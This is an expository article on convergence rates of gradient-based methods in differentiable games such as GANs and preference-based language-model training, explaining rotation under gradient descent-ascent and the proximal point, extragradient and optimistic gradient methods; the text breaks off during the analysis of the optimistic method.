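# Convergence rates of gradient-based methods for differentiable games in machine learning

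## What is a differentiable game, and why does its speed of convergence matter?

A differentiable game is a mathematical model of several learners, called players, that train at the same time. Each player has its own parameters and tries to minimize its own loss, a number that depends smoothly on the parameters of all the players. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), for instance, one neural network produces artificial images while another tries to tell them from real ones, so each network's loss depends on what the other does. Players usually train by gradient steps, in which each player moves its parameters a little in the direction that reduces its own loss fastest. The usual goal is an equilibrium, where no player can reduce its loss by changing only its own parameters. A convergence rate is a proven bound on how far the players can still be from that goal after a given number of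 steps.

### Players, losses and the game vector field

*The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) defines a differentiable game as a set of n players with n losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, each twice continuously differentiable. Player i controls one block ωᵢ of the joint parameter vector ω = (ω₁, …, ωₙ), but its loss ℓᵢ(ω) depends on all of ω. The losses need not be convex, so the players may be neural networks.

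Stacking the players' gradients gives the game vector field

v(ω) = (∇₁ℓ₁(ω), …, ∇ₙℓₙ(ω)),

where ∇ᵢ is the gradient in player i's own parameters only. In the plain gradient method all players step at once, with a step size (or learning rate) η:

ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − η v(ωₜ).

The matrix of derivatives of v is the game Jacobian, J. Its diagonal blocks contain the curvature of each player's loss with respect to that player's own parameters, and its off-diagonal blocks describe how a change in one player's parameters affects another player's gradient. With a single player, J is the Hessian of the loss, which is symmetric and therefore has real eigenvalues. With several players, J need not be symmetric, so its eigenvalues can be complex.

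A two-player game is zero-sum when ℓ₂ = −ℓ₁, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A single function f then describes the game, with the first player choosing x to minimise f(x, y) and the second choosing y to maximise it. This is a min-max problem, and the plain gradient method applied to it is called gradient descent-ascent (GDA). The smallest interesting case is f(x, y) = xy. Here v = (y, −x), the rows of J are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the eigenvalues of J are i and −i, which are purely imaginary. Imaginary eigenvalues produce rotation, so GDA circles the solution at (0, 0) without approaching it. The bilinear game, min over x and max over y of xᵀAy plus linear terms, extends this example to many dimensions and is the standard model of pure rotation.

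### Games in machine learning

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the best-known game of this kind. A generator G turns random noise z into samples, and a discriminator D outputs the probability that a sample came from the data. The discriminator tries to raise, and the generator to lower, the value

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

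with x drawn from the real data. Early in training the discriminator rejects the generator's samples with such confidence that this loss gives the generator almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator maximise log D(G(z)) instead. The stationary points stay where they were, but the two losses no longer cancel, so the GAN that people actually train is often not a min-max problem. The connection to the bilinear game is quite direct. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, took a common GAN variant, the Wasserstein GAN, made both players linear, and obtained a bilinear game.

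Adversarial training aims to produce classifiers that resist small malicious changes to their input. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates it as a min-max problem. The inner maximisation finds the permitted change to each input that most increases the classifier's loss, and the outer minimisation fits the classifier's parameters to those worst cases. The inner maximum also measures the classifier's robustness.

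In actor-critic reinforcement learning, an actor network chooses actions and a critic network predicts the future reward they will bring. The critic minimises its prediction error, while the actor maximises the critic's prediction. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) points out that this setup resembles a GAN. In both, only one model has direct access to the outside information (rewards or real samples), and the other has to learn from the first model's error signals. The actor and critic can fail together even though their objectives are not opposed. An actor optimised against a wrong critic may settle on a poor policy and explore so little that the critic never gets the data it needs to correct its predictions.

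In the most recent of these games, the players are language models. A model's policy is the probability distribution over its responses to a prompt. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaced the usual reward model, which scores each response, with a preference model, which estimates the probability that a person prefers one response to another. Two policies compete, and each one's payoff is its probability of winning the comparison. The payoffs sum to one, so the game is zero-sum up to a constant. An equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any other policy.

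A small example from Munos and colleagues shows how this can help. Suppose there are three answers and three almost equally common types of people, whose combined preferences form a cycle: about two thirds prefer the second answer to the first, about two thirds the first to the third, and about two thirds the third to the second. Scoring each answer cannot represent this cycle. If one type is slightly rarer than the others, a reward model gives the first answer a marginally higher score, and a policy that maximises the score gives that answer every time, whereas the equilibrium policy spreads its responses almost evenly over the three. In practice, a penalty keeps the policy near a reference model. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that this penalty makes the payoff strictly concave for one player and strictly convex for the other, so the equilibrium is unique.

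### Equilibria, stationary points and monotone games

A Nash equilibrium is a point ω* at which no player can lower its loss by changing only its own parameters. In a min-max problem, this means f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for all x and y, and the point is also called a saddle point.

Gradient methods look for something weaker, a stationary point, where v(ω) = 0. If the parameters are constrained, as when a GAN's designer clips the discriminator's weights to an interval, the condition becomes that no player can lower its loss to first order by moving in an allowed direction. Gidel and colleagues write this as a variational inequality: find ω* with v(ω*)·(ω − ω*) ≥ 0 for every allowed ω. Much of the theory of games in machine learning comes from older work on variational inequalities.

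Every Nash equilibrium is a stationary point, but a stationary point need not be a Nash equilibrium. Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of a game in which the players have losses x² + y² and −(x² + y²). Here v = (2x, −2y), which vanishes at the origin. The first player cannot lower its loss there by changing x, but the second player's loss is at its maximum in y, so moving y in either direction would lower it. The second player can keep lowering its loss without limit, so the game has no Nash equilibrium. In games between neural networks, an equilibrium may not exist either, and much of the theory deals instead with stationary points or with local equilibria, where no player gains from a small change to its own parameters.

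Monotone games remove the difficulty. A game is monotone if

(v(ω) − v(ω′))·(ω − ω′) ≥ 0

for every pair of points. To see what this does, pick two points that differ only in player i's block. The inequality then reduces to a statement about player i alone: its gradient never turns back against the direction of travel, which is to say that its loss is convex in its own parameters. For a convex function a zero gradient marks a global minimum. So if v(ω) = 0, every player is already at its best reply to the others, and ω is a Nash equilibrium.

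Convexity of each loss in its own player's parameters is necessary for monotonicity, but not sufficient in general. For example, if ℓ₁ = x²/2 + 3xy and ℓ₂ = y²/2 + 3xy, each loss is convex in its own player's variable and the origin is a Nash equilibrium. But moving from the origin in the direction (1, −1) makes the product above negative, and gradient steps carry the players away from the equilibrium. In zero-sum games, convexity of each player's loss is sufficient, so the game is monotone if f is convex in x and concave in y.

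Three constants appear in nearly every rate. The Lipschitz constant L limits how fast v can change: ‖v(ω) − v(ω′)‖ ≤ L‖ω − ω′‖. The strong-monotonicity constant μ is the largest number for which

(v(ω) − v(ω′))·(ω − ω′) ≥ μ‖ω − ω′‖²

always holds, and a game with μ > 0 is strongly monotone. Such a game has at most one stationary point, because for two of them the left side would be zero. The bilinear game is monotone by the narrowest margin: the product is exactly zero for every pair of points, so μ = 0. It still has a third constant in its favour, γ, a lower bound on the singular values of J, which for a bilinear game is the smallest singular value of A. Azizian, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2020), in *A Tight and Unified Analysis of Gradient-Based Methods*, use μ and γ together to cover the range between strongly monotone and bilinear games.

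Gidel and colleagues state that GANs built from neural networks give non-monotone problems, and a recent survey, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes neural games as usually nonconvex in one player and nonconcave in the other. Most of the sharp convergence rates are proved for simpler games, which resemble neural games at best near a well-behaved equilibrium.

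### What a rate measures

Convergence is linear if the error shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step, so that after t steps it is at most a constant times qᵗ, with q below 1. On a logarithmic scale, this bound is a straight line. With a sublinear rate, such as 1/t or 1/√t, each further digit of accuracy takes more steps than the one before. The rates can be compared by the number of steps needed to cut the error by a given factor, counted here from the initial error for linear rates and from the error at the first step for sublinear ones.

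| Error proportional to | Steps for a thousandfold cut | Steps for a millionfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9ᵗ | 66 | 132 |
| 0.99ᵗ | 688 | 1,375 |
| 0.999ᵗ | 6,905 | 13,809 |
| 1/t | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1/√t | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000,000 |

A linear rate eventually overtakes a 1/t rate, but sometimes only at a higher accuracy than anyone needs. If the error shrinks by a factor of 0.999 per step, the first thousandfold cut takes almost seven times as many steps as it would at a 1/t rate. The constants therefore matter, and in strongly monotone games they depend mostly on the ratio L/μ. For the optimistic gradient method, Gidel and colleagues proved that the squared distance to the solution shrinks by a factor of 1 − μ/(4L) per step. At that rate, cutting the squared distance a thousandfold takes about 2,760 steps if L/μ is 100 and about 276,000 if it is 10,000.

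A proved rate is a worst-case guarantee for every game in a stated class, and a particular game may well converge faster. A global rate holds from any starting point, while a local rate holds only once the players are near the solution, where the eigenvalues of J govern the motion.

"Error" itself can mean different things, and papers use three main measures.

The distance to the solution, ‖ω − ω*‖, is the most direct, but nobody can compute it during training because ω* is unknown.

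The squared norm of the game vector field, ‖v(ω)‖², can be computed from the current gradients alone. In *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent*, Surina, Suggala and colleagues (2026) proved that it falls at the sublinear rate 1/t for a form of GDA with a shrinking pull towards the starting point, in every convex-concave problem with Lipschitz gradients and a solution. The norm itself falls only as 1/√t, so cutting it a thousandfold means cutting its square a millionfold, which corresponds to the bottom row of the table.

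The duality gap applies to min-max problems. It is the most that the two players together could gain if each switched to its best reply while the other stood still:

gap(x, y) = max over y′ of f(x, y′) − min over x′ of f(x′, y).

The gap is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium. For f = xy with both variables between −1 and 1, it equals |x| + |y|. Without these bounds, the gap would be infinite almost everywhere, so results about it usually assume a bounded domain.

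In a convex-concave problem, a point close to the solution has a small ‖v(ω)‖, and a small ‖v(ω)‖ implies a small gap. The first holds because the Lipschitz condition gives ‖v(ω)‖ ≤ L‖ω − ω*‖ when v(ω*) = 0, and the second because convexity bounds the gap by ‖v(ω)‖ times the diameter of the domain. The converses need more assumptions. With f = 0.001xy, for example, the point (1, 1) has a tiny ‖v(ω)‖ and a tiny gap but is as far from the solution as the domain allows. A convergence rate for the gap therefore does not by itself give one for the distance.

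It also matters whether the error is measured at the last iterate or the averaged iterate. The last iterate is the set of parameters the players hold when training stops, and the averaged iterate is the mean of all the parameters they visited. Players who circle an equilibrium never reach it, but the mean of their positions may lie close to it, and many classical theorems concern only this mean. According to *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026), researchers have gradually shifted their attention to the last iterate in recent years, largely because applications require it.

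### Why these games need rates

The property we want from a game often holds only at its equilibrium. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, for a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p/(p + q) for each sample, where p is the density of the real data and q that of the generated data. The generator's loss against this discriminator equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of difference between distributions that is zero only when they agree. The loss does not measure this difference against any other discriminator. Their proof that the generator ends up matching the data assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every round, and that the generator can adjust its distribution directly rather than through the weights of a network. The other games have the same weakness. A classifier trained against an attacker that doesn't find the worst-case attack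 may be less robust than its loss suggests, and a language model that hasn't reached equilibrium may lose to an untested competitor.

In a game, waiting for the losses to level off can be a very unreliable way to decide when to stop training. If the players of f = xy circle the origin, xy swings between positive and negative values while their distance to the solution stays the same. At the point (1, 0), both losses are zero, their equilibrium values, even though the second player could immediately lower its loss by changing y. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018) describe the same problem in practice in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*. The loss curves of a GAN oscillate, and it is hard to tell from them whether the model is improving, because each player can undo the other's progress.

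Grnarova and colleagues proposed the duality gap as a substitute, and proved that for networks of unlimited capacity it is at least as large as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and generated data. A small gap would then indicate a good generator. Computing the exact gap is NP-hard for neural players, as Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020) note in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, so in practice one trains a copy of each player for a while and treats the result as its best reply. Sidheekh and colleagues found that at any stationary point the copies start with zero gradient and never move, so the estimated gap is zero even if the point is not an equilibrium. They fix this by randomly perturbing the copies before training them. The estimate is still only as good as the search for a best reply, which is reason enough to want a theorem that bounds the error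 in advance.

Averaging helps less here than in convex problems, where its guarantee rests on Jensen's inequality, which states that the loss at an average of points is no greater than the average of their losses. *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning* (2020) observes that the inequality no longer applies to the landscapes of GANs. For example, the loss (w² − 1)² is zero at w = 1 and at w = −1, but one at their mean. Averaging the weights of a GAN's generator does often improve its samples, as *The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training* (2018) reports, but the convex theorem doesn't guarantee this. In a preference game, one could average the policies themselves by choosing a past model at random for each response, and the convex theory would then apply to the mixture. This requires storing the past models, and Munos and colleagues give the memory needed as a reason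 to want an algorithm whose last iterate converges.

The computation required for each step also matters. Goodfellow and colleagues considered it computationally prohibitive to train the discriminator to its optimum in every round, and in their experiments they gave it one gradient step for each generator step. Gidel and colleagues ran their GAN comparisons for 500,000 generator updates with each of five random seeds. Methods also differ in how much computation they need per update. The extragradient method, one of the main alternatives to GDA, computes gradients at two points for every update, so a fair comparison counts gradients rather than updates.

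Ordinary minimisation has most of these practical troubles too, but it has a guarantee of progress that games lack. If a single loss f has an L-Lipschitz gradient, a gradient step of size 1/L lowers f by at least ‖∇f‖²/(2L). Since f cannot fall below its minimum, at least one point visited within t steps has a squared gradient norm of at most 2L(f(ω₀) − min f)/t. This argument does not use convexity, and it covers one-player training with exact gradients whenever the loss is smooth enough. It fails in games because the other players move at the same time and may raise a player's loss by more than that player's own step lowers it. The players usually cannot all descend some other function together either, since v is the gradient of a single function only if J is symmetric everywhere. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*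 that without convexity, no first-order method can make up for the missing guarantee in general. To prove a convergence rate for a game, one has to find some other quantity that shrinks.

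## Why does ordinary gradient descent go round in circles?

The game f(x, y) = xy is a simple example of the problem. The first player lowers x when y is positive and raises it when y is negative. The second player raises y when x is positive and lowers it when x is negative. If the players start at (1, 0), y rises because x is positive. Once y is positive, x falls through zero. Then y falls because x is negative, and the players circle the equilibrium at (0, 0).

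### Three ways to play xy

Suppose first that both players move continuously, so that dx/dt = −y and dy/dt = x. The squared distance to the equilibrium then changes at the rate

d(x² + y²)/dt = −2xy + 2xy = 0.

The players stay on a circle for ever and complete one turn every 2π units of time.

Real training takes finite steps. If both players step at once, then xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηyₜ and yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + ηxₜ. On squaring and adding, the cross terms cancel and leave

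xₜ₊₁² + yₜ₊₁² = (1 + η²)(xₜ² + yₜ²).

So every step takes the players further out. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) explain geometrically in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* that the continuous motion follows the circle, but a finite step follows the tangent, which lies outside the circle. With η = 0.1, one turn takes about 63 steps and increases the distance from the centre by 37%. With η = 0.01, one turn takes 628 steps and increases the distance by only 3%, but the players still never get closer.

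A cleverer schedule of step sizes doesn't help either, as long as none of them is negative. Shugart and Altschuler (2025), in *Negative Stepsizes Make Gradient-Descent-Ascent Converge*, let the first player use a step α and the second a step β, both of which may change over time. The update matrix has rows (1, −α) and (β, 1), and its determinant is 1 + αβ. A determinant is the factor by which a map changes areas, so a patch of starting points never shrinks, whereas convergence would require it to shrink to nothing. They show that the failure extends to every bilinear game. (Negative steps do offer a way out, which belongs with the fastest methods.)

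Averaging the iterates is the classical remedy for circling, but with a constant step size the spiral grows geometrically and the average diverges too, as Gidel, Askari Hemmat and colleagues (2018) point out in *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics*. The step size has to depend on the number of steps, T. If the players start at distance one from the origin and use η = 1/√T, their distance is at most 1.65 throughout the T steps, and the average of their positions ends up within 2.7/√T of the origin. Only the average converges, and its rate is sublinear.

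The third possibility is that the players take turns, so that the second player responds to the first player's new position:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − ηyₜ, yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + ηxₜ₊₁.

With alternating updates, x² + y² − ηxy stays constant from step to step, as substitution confirms. For η below 2 its level curves are ellipses, so the players remain on a closed orbit. At η = 0.1 the orbit is nearly a circle, and the distance to the equilibrium varies by about 5% along it. Bailey and colleagues proved the corresponding result for general bilinear games. They also point out that alternating updates are the leapfrog method from physics, which belongs to a family of schemes that approximately conserve energy in simulations of systems such as planetary orbits. Alternation therefore prevents divergence, but the last iterate still doesn't converge.

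### Attraction and rotation

The same calculation works near any stationary point ω*. There v(ω) is approximately J(ω − ω*), so one simultaneous step multiplies the error ω − ω* by the matrix I − ηJ. Along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ, the step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ. A pair of complex conjugate eigenvalues corresponds to motion in a plane.

Write λ = a + ib. In continuous time the mode evolves as e^(−λt), so the real part a makes it shrink and the imaginary part b makes it turn. In discrete time,

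|1 − ηλ|² = 1 − 2ηa + η²(a² + b²).

The second term is the attraction. The third arises because the step is finite, and it includes the outward drift from moving along the tangent. For the game xy, a is 0 and b is 1, so the factor is again 1 + η².

The mode shrinks only if the attraction outweighs the drift, which requires

η < 2a/(a² + b²).

*The Numerics of GANs* (Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger, 2017) derives this limit and attributes much of the difficulty of training GANs to it. With a single player there is no rotation, so b is zero and the limit is 2/a, which means that a flatter loss permits a longer step. In a game where b is much larger than a, the limit is roughly 2a/b², so weaker attraction requires a shorter step. Weak attraction also means that the players get less close to the equilibrium for each unit they move. Because of these two effects, the number of steps grows as the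 square of b/a.

If a is negative for some mode, no positive step size makes that mode shrink. The sign of the real parts is therefore the basic test of whether training can converge locally, and *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) still uses this test.

The spectral radius ρ of the update is the largest value of |1 − ηλ| over all modes. If ρ is below 1, a classical theorem guarantees linear convergence from any starting point close enough to ω*, with an error after t steps of at most about a constant times ρᵗ. The constant can be large when the eigenvectors of J are far from perpendicular, and the error may then grow for a while before it falls.

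### The rate of the plain gradient method

A game usually has many modes, and a single step size has to serve them all. Gidel and colleagues worked out how the best step depends on the eigenvalues, and Azizian and colleagues simplified the result. If every eigenvalue has a positive real part, the step η = min Re(1/λ) gives

ρ² ≤ 1 − min Re(1/λ) · min Re(λ),

where each minimum runs over the eigenvalues of J at ω*.

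The proof uses Re(1/λ) = a/(a² + b²), which means the chosen step satisfies η(a² + b²) ≤ a for every mode. The drift term η²(a² + b²) is then at most ηa, half of the attraction term, so |1 − ηλ|² ≤ 1 − ηa. The right-hand side is largest for the mode with the smallest a, so its value there bounds every mode.

Azizian and colleagues also showed that no other constant step does much better. For every η > 0,

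ρ² ≥ 1 − 4 min Re(1/λ) · min Re(λ).

This too follows from the formula for a single mode. If the step size is 2 min Re(1/λ) or more, at least one mode doesn't shrink. With any smaller step size, the mode with the smallest a has |1 − ηλ|² ≥ (1 − ηa)² ≥ 1 − 2ηa, and substituting the upper limit for η gives the factor 4. The slow rate is therefore due to the method rather than a loose proof. When convergence is slow, tuning the step size can reduce the number of iterations by at most a factor of about four.

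In a strongly monotone game, every eigenvalue λ has a real part of at least μ and an absolute value of at most L, so Re(1/λ) is at least μ/L² and the bound becomes ρ² ≤ 1 − μ²/L². In single-player minimisation the eigenvalues are real, so Re(1/λ) is at least 1/L and the bound is ρ² ≤ 1 − μ/L. Rotation can thus increase the number of steps from the order of L/μ to the order of (L/μ)².

A game that Azizian and colleagues use as an example adds a little attraction to xy:

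f(x, y) = (ε/2)(x² − y²) + xy.

The rows of J are (ε, 1) and (−1, ε), and its eigenvalues are ε ± i. One simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance by 1 − 2ηε + η²(1 + ε²). The best constant step is η = ε/(1 + ε²), and it gives

ρ² = 1 − ε²/(1 + ε²),

so the upper bound holds with equality. For ε = 0.01, the best step is about 0.01 and brings the players closer by only 0.005%. A thousandfold reduction of the distance takes about 138,000 steps. Nor is there room to hurry, since any step above 0.02 drives the players away. By comparison, gradient descent on a single quadratic loss with curvatures between 0.01 and 1 can use a step of 1 and needs at most 688 steps.

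If the players of this game take turns, the update matrix has determinant (1 − ηε)². As long as its eigenvalues form a complex pair, each has size exactly 1 − ηε, and the drift term disappears. A step of η = 1 is now safe for small ε, and the error shrinks by a factor of 1 − ε per step in the long run.

| ε | Best simultaneous step | Simultaneous steps for a thousandfold cut | Alternating steps at η = 1 (approximate) |
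|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 1,389 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 138,000 | 690 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 13.8 million | 6,900 |

*Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves that this advantage holds generally near the solution of a strongly convex-strongly concave problem. It bounds ρ by 1 − 1/(4κ²) for simultaneous steps and by 1 − 1/(2κ) for alternating ones, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature constant, essentially L/μ. With alternating steps, the coupling between the players makes the problem no harder, in the worst case, than two separate minimisations.

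People who train GANs mostly use alternating steps, but most proofs concern simultaneous ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the preference for simultaneous steps to convenience, since an alternating update composes two half-steps and its spectral radius doesn't follow simply from those of the two halves. Their guarantee is local, and they extended it to arbitrary starting points only for problems with a bilinear coupling, with the help of a computer search. For strongly convex-strongly concave problems in general, Shugart and Altschuler cite a global bound of order κ^1.5 steps.

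### When only some directions are curved

Strong monotonicity requires curvature in every direction, which the ε game has. But rotation can help when some directions are flat, because it carries errors from flat directions into curved ones. Take f(x, y) = xy + (α/2)x², where only the first player's loss is curved. For 0 < α < 2, the eigenvalues of J are α/2 ± i√(1 − α²/4). Both have positive real part α/2, the average of the two players' curvatures, α and 0. An error in y becomes an error in x a quarter turn later, where the curvature reduces it.

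In *Local Convergence of Gradient Methods for Min-Max Games*, Wang and Chizat (2023) determined exactly when this works. At a local equilibrium of a min-max problem, J splits into a symmetric part S, which holds the players' own curvatures, and an antisymmetric part A, which holds their coupling. By itself, A makes the players circle in a set of planes. If J is invertible, every eigenvalue of J has a positive real part if and only if no eigenvector of A lies entirely in the flat directions of S, which means that each plane of rotation must include a direction in which S has curvature.

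The condition fails for f = x₁y₁ + 2x₂y₂ + (α/2)x₁². The first pair of variables spirals in, but f has no curvature in the second pair, which circles forever. For any fixed non-zero S, though, almost every choice of coupling satisfies the condition. In this example, tilting the curved direction slightly from x₁ towards x₂ is enough to make it hold.

Convergence can still be slow in the cases that "almost every" covers. For small α, a tilt by an angle θ gives the second pair an attraction of about (α/2)sin²θ. At θ = 0.1 that is about a hundredth of α/2. Simultaneous updates must use smaller steps when the attraction is weaker, so they need roughly ten thousand times as many steps as they would with an attraction of α/2.

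Convergence can be faster in large games with random coupling. Wang and Chizat studied the case where the coupling is much stronger than the curvature and the planes of rotation point in random directions. If the curvature is spread over enough directions, the slowest mode shrinks at a rate of the order of the *average* curvature, whereas in minimisation the smallest curvature determines the slowest rate. For example, if half of all directions are flat and the other half have curvature 1, gradient descent on a single loss never moves along the flat half, but in the game all modes shrink at comparable rates. If only a few directions are curved, the slowest mode can be much slower, and the typical rate falls as the dimension grows.

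The result applies to continuous time or very small steps. With finite simultaneous steps, the drift term returns, so the steps must still be tiny when the coupling is strong. Alternating steps converge at close to the continuous-time rate.

Curvature in every direction for one player is enough for convergence if the coupling reaches every direction of the other. *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable* (2017) gave eigenvalue bounds for the case in which the other player has no curvature at all. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) builds on these bounds, because the Jacobian of a GAN can have this form at equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues allow the other player's loss to be convex and give convergence rates. These rates depend on κ_y, which is L divided by the smallest curvature of the curved player, and κ_c, which is L divided by the smallest singular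 value of the coupling matrix. Simultaneous gradient descent needs on the order of max(κ_yκ_c², κ_y²) steps, and alternating gradient descent needs on the order of max(κ_c², κ_y). Both therefore need many steps when the coupling is weak in some direction.

Partial curvature means that adding parameters to a game can speed up convergence. Wang and Chizat considered players who choose probability distributions over a continuous range of strategies, in a game whose equilibrium uses only finitely many of them. If the players already know the right strategies and adjust only their probabilities, the game is bilinear and has no curvature. Letting the strategies move as well adds parameters that introduce curvature. In their experiments with a random payoff function, an extragradient-type method mostly converged faster locally on this larger problem, even though it didn't start with the right strategies.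 For certain special payoffs, the condition on the planes fails and the faster rate is lost.

Giving one player a much higher learning rate than the other does not appear to be a useful way to exploit uneven curvature. An and Lu (2025), in *Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics*, analysed this for quadratic min-max problems. If the second player learns r times as fast as the first, their bound on the continuous-time rate is proportional to the smaller of 1 and r, so raising r above 1 does not improve the bound. A large r also slows convergence in practice, because the step size has to shrink as 1/r to keep the faster player stable, so the best ratio is of order one. Their method comes from the theory of kinetic equations, where friction acts only on velocities and motion spreads its effect to positions. *Local Algebraic Stability of Wasserstein Gradient Descent-Ascent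 and Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) extends this method to games between probability distributions, and obtains convergence at a power-law rate without the spectral gap that earlier exponential rates required.

All of this depends on the game being zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, the coupling is antisymmetric, so it rotates the players without pushing them outwards. In the earlier example with losses x²/2 + 3xy and y²/2 + 3xy, the coupling is symmetric and the eigenvalues of J are 4 and −2, so the players move away from the equilibrium without rotating.

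## How do extragradient and optimistic methods reach the equilibrium?

On f = xy, the plain gradient method steps outside the circle because it uses the gradient at the players' current point. Extragradient and optimistic methods use a gradient from further along the path, where it points back into the circle.

### The proximal point method

The ideal version uses the gradient at the landing point itself:

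ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − η v(ωₜ₊₁).

This is the proximal point method, which dates from the 1970s. On xy with η = 0.5, players who start at (1, 0) move to the point (x, y) that satisfies x = 1 − 0.5y and y = 0.5x. The solution is (0.8, 0.4), whose squared distance from the equilibrium is 0.8.

Rearranging the equation gives ωₜ = ωₜ₊₁ + ηv(ωₜ₊₁), so a gradient step with the sign reversed leads from the new point back to the old one. On xy, a gradient step in either direction multiplies the squared distance to the equilibrium by 1 + η². Each update therefore divides the squared distance by 1 + η², which is why the players always move inwards.

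The same reasoning works in any monotone game with a solution ω*. Subtracting ω* from both sides and squaring gives

‖ωₜ − ω*‖² = ‖ωₜ₊₁ − ω*‖² + 2η v(ωₜ₊₁)·(ωₜ₊₁ − ω*) + η²‖v(ωₜ₊₁)‖².

Monotonicity keeps the middle term from being negative, and strong monotonicity makes it at least 2ημ‖ωₜ₊₁ − ω*‖². For the last term, Azizian and colleagues show that if every singular value of J is at least γ everywhere, then ‖v(ω)‖ ≥ γ‖ω − ω*‖. Together these give

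‖ωₜ₊₁ − ω*‖² ≤ ‖ωₜ − ω*‖² / (1 + 2ημ + η²γ²).

Either constant is enough for a linear rate, and η has no upper limit. Near a stationary point, each step multiplies a mode with eigenvalue λ by 1/(1 + ηλ), so a larger η always speeds up convergence in a monotone game.

The update is hard to compute because ωₜ₊₁ appears on both sides. Mokhtari, Ozdaglar and Pattathil (2019), in *A Unified Analysis of Extra-gradient and Optimistic Gradient Methods*, write each step as a min-max problem whose objective is f plus ‖x − xₜ‖²/(2η) minus ‖y − yₜ‖²/(2η). For a quadratic f, each step requires solving a linear system. For neural networks, each step would require a whole training run, so practitioners rarely use the method. It serves mainly as the standard that methods needing less computation try to approximate.

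### Extragradient: two passes towards the landing point

We can find the landing point by guessing it and correcting the guess. The landing point is the z for which φ(z) = z, where φ(z) = ωₜ − ηv(z). If ηL is below 1, φ brings any two points closer together, so applying it repeatedly converges to the landing point from any first guess.

Take ωₜ itself as the first guess. One application of φ gives ωₜ − ηv(ωₜ), which is the plain gradient step. A second application gives the extragradient method (EG), which G. M. Korpelevich proposed in 1976:

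u = ωₜ − ηv(ωₜ), ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − ηv(u).

The players compute the gradient at the trial point u and use it to step from ωₜ. On xy with η = 0.5, the trial point from (1, 0) is (1, 0.5). The game vector field there is (0.5, −1), so the players move from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.5).

| Method on xy, η = 0.5 | Position after one step from (1, 0) | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (1, 0.5) | 1.25 |
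| Extragradient | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.8125 |
| Proximal point | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.8 |

These factors apply at every later step too, since on xy each method simply rotates and rescales the players' position.

In terms of eigenvalues, EG multiplies a mode by 1 − ηλ + η²λ². These are the first three terms of the series for the proximal factor,

1/(1 + ηλ) = 1 − ηλ + η²λ² − η³λ³ + …,

while the plain gradient method has only the first two. The third term is what cures the rotation. If λ = ib is purely imaginary, λ² = −b² is real and negative, so the term η²λ² pulls the mode inwards. The squared size of the factor is then 1 − η²b² + η⁴b⁴, which is below 1 whenever ηb is between 0 and 1. Mokhtari and colleagues prove that the approximation also holds for general smooth functions, convex or not: as η shrinks, the distance between the EG and proximal landing points vanishes faster than η².

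Unlike the method it approximates, EG does not converge for every step size. In a bilinear game with singular values between γ and L, η must be below 1/L. The best step size is η = 1/√(L² + γ²), and if L is much larger than γ, the squared distance to the equilibrium then shrinks by a factor of about 1 − γ²/L² per step. More passes of φ would not remove the limit, because the passes converge only if φ brings points closer together. Azizian and colleagues find that passes beyond the second gain at most a constant factor.

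### Optimistic gradient: one gradient per step

EG computes two gradients per step and uses one of them only to choose a trial point. The optimistic gradient method (OG) saves that gradient by reusing the one from the previous trial point:

uₜ = ωₜ − ηv(uₜ₋₁), ωₜ₊₁ = ωₜ − ηv(uₜ).

Substituting the second equation into the first removes the base points ωₜ and leaves a rule for the trial points alone:

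uₜ₊₁ = uₜ − 2ηv(uₜ) + ηv(uₜ₋₁).

This is the usual form of OG, with the trial points as its iterates. The players step along v(uₜ) + (v(uₜ) − v(uₜ₋₁)), which would be the gradient at the next point if the gradient changed by the same amount as last time. The only thing the method needs beyond the plain gradient method is memory for one old gradient. In *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Yu (2019) trace the method to a 1980 paper by L. D. Popov and note that Daskalakis and colleagues rediscovered it in 2018 for training GANs.

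Since each update depends on two past points, every eigenvalue λ produces two factors, the roots z of

z² = (1 − 2ηλ)z + ηλ.

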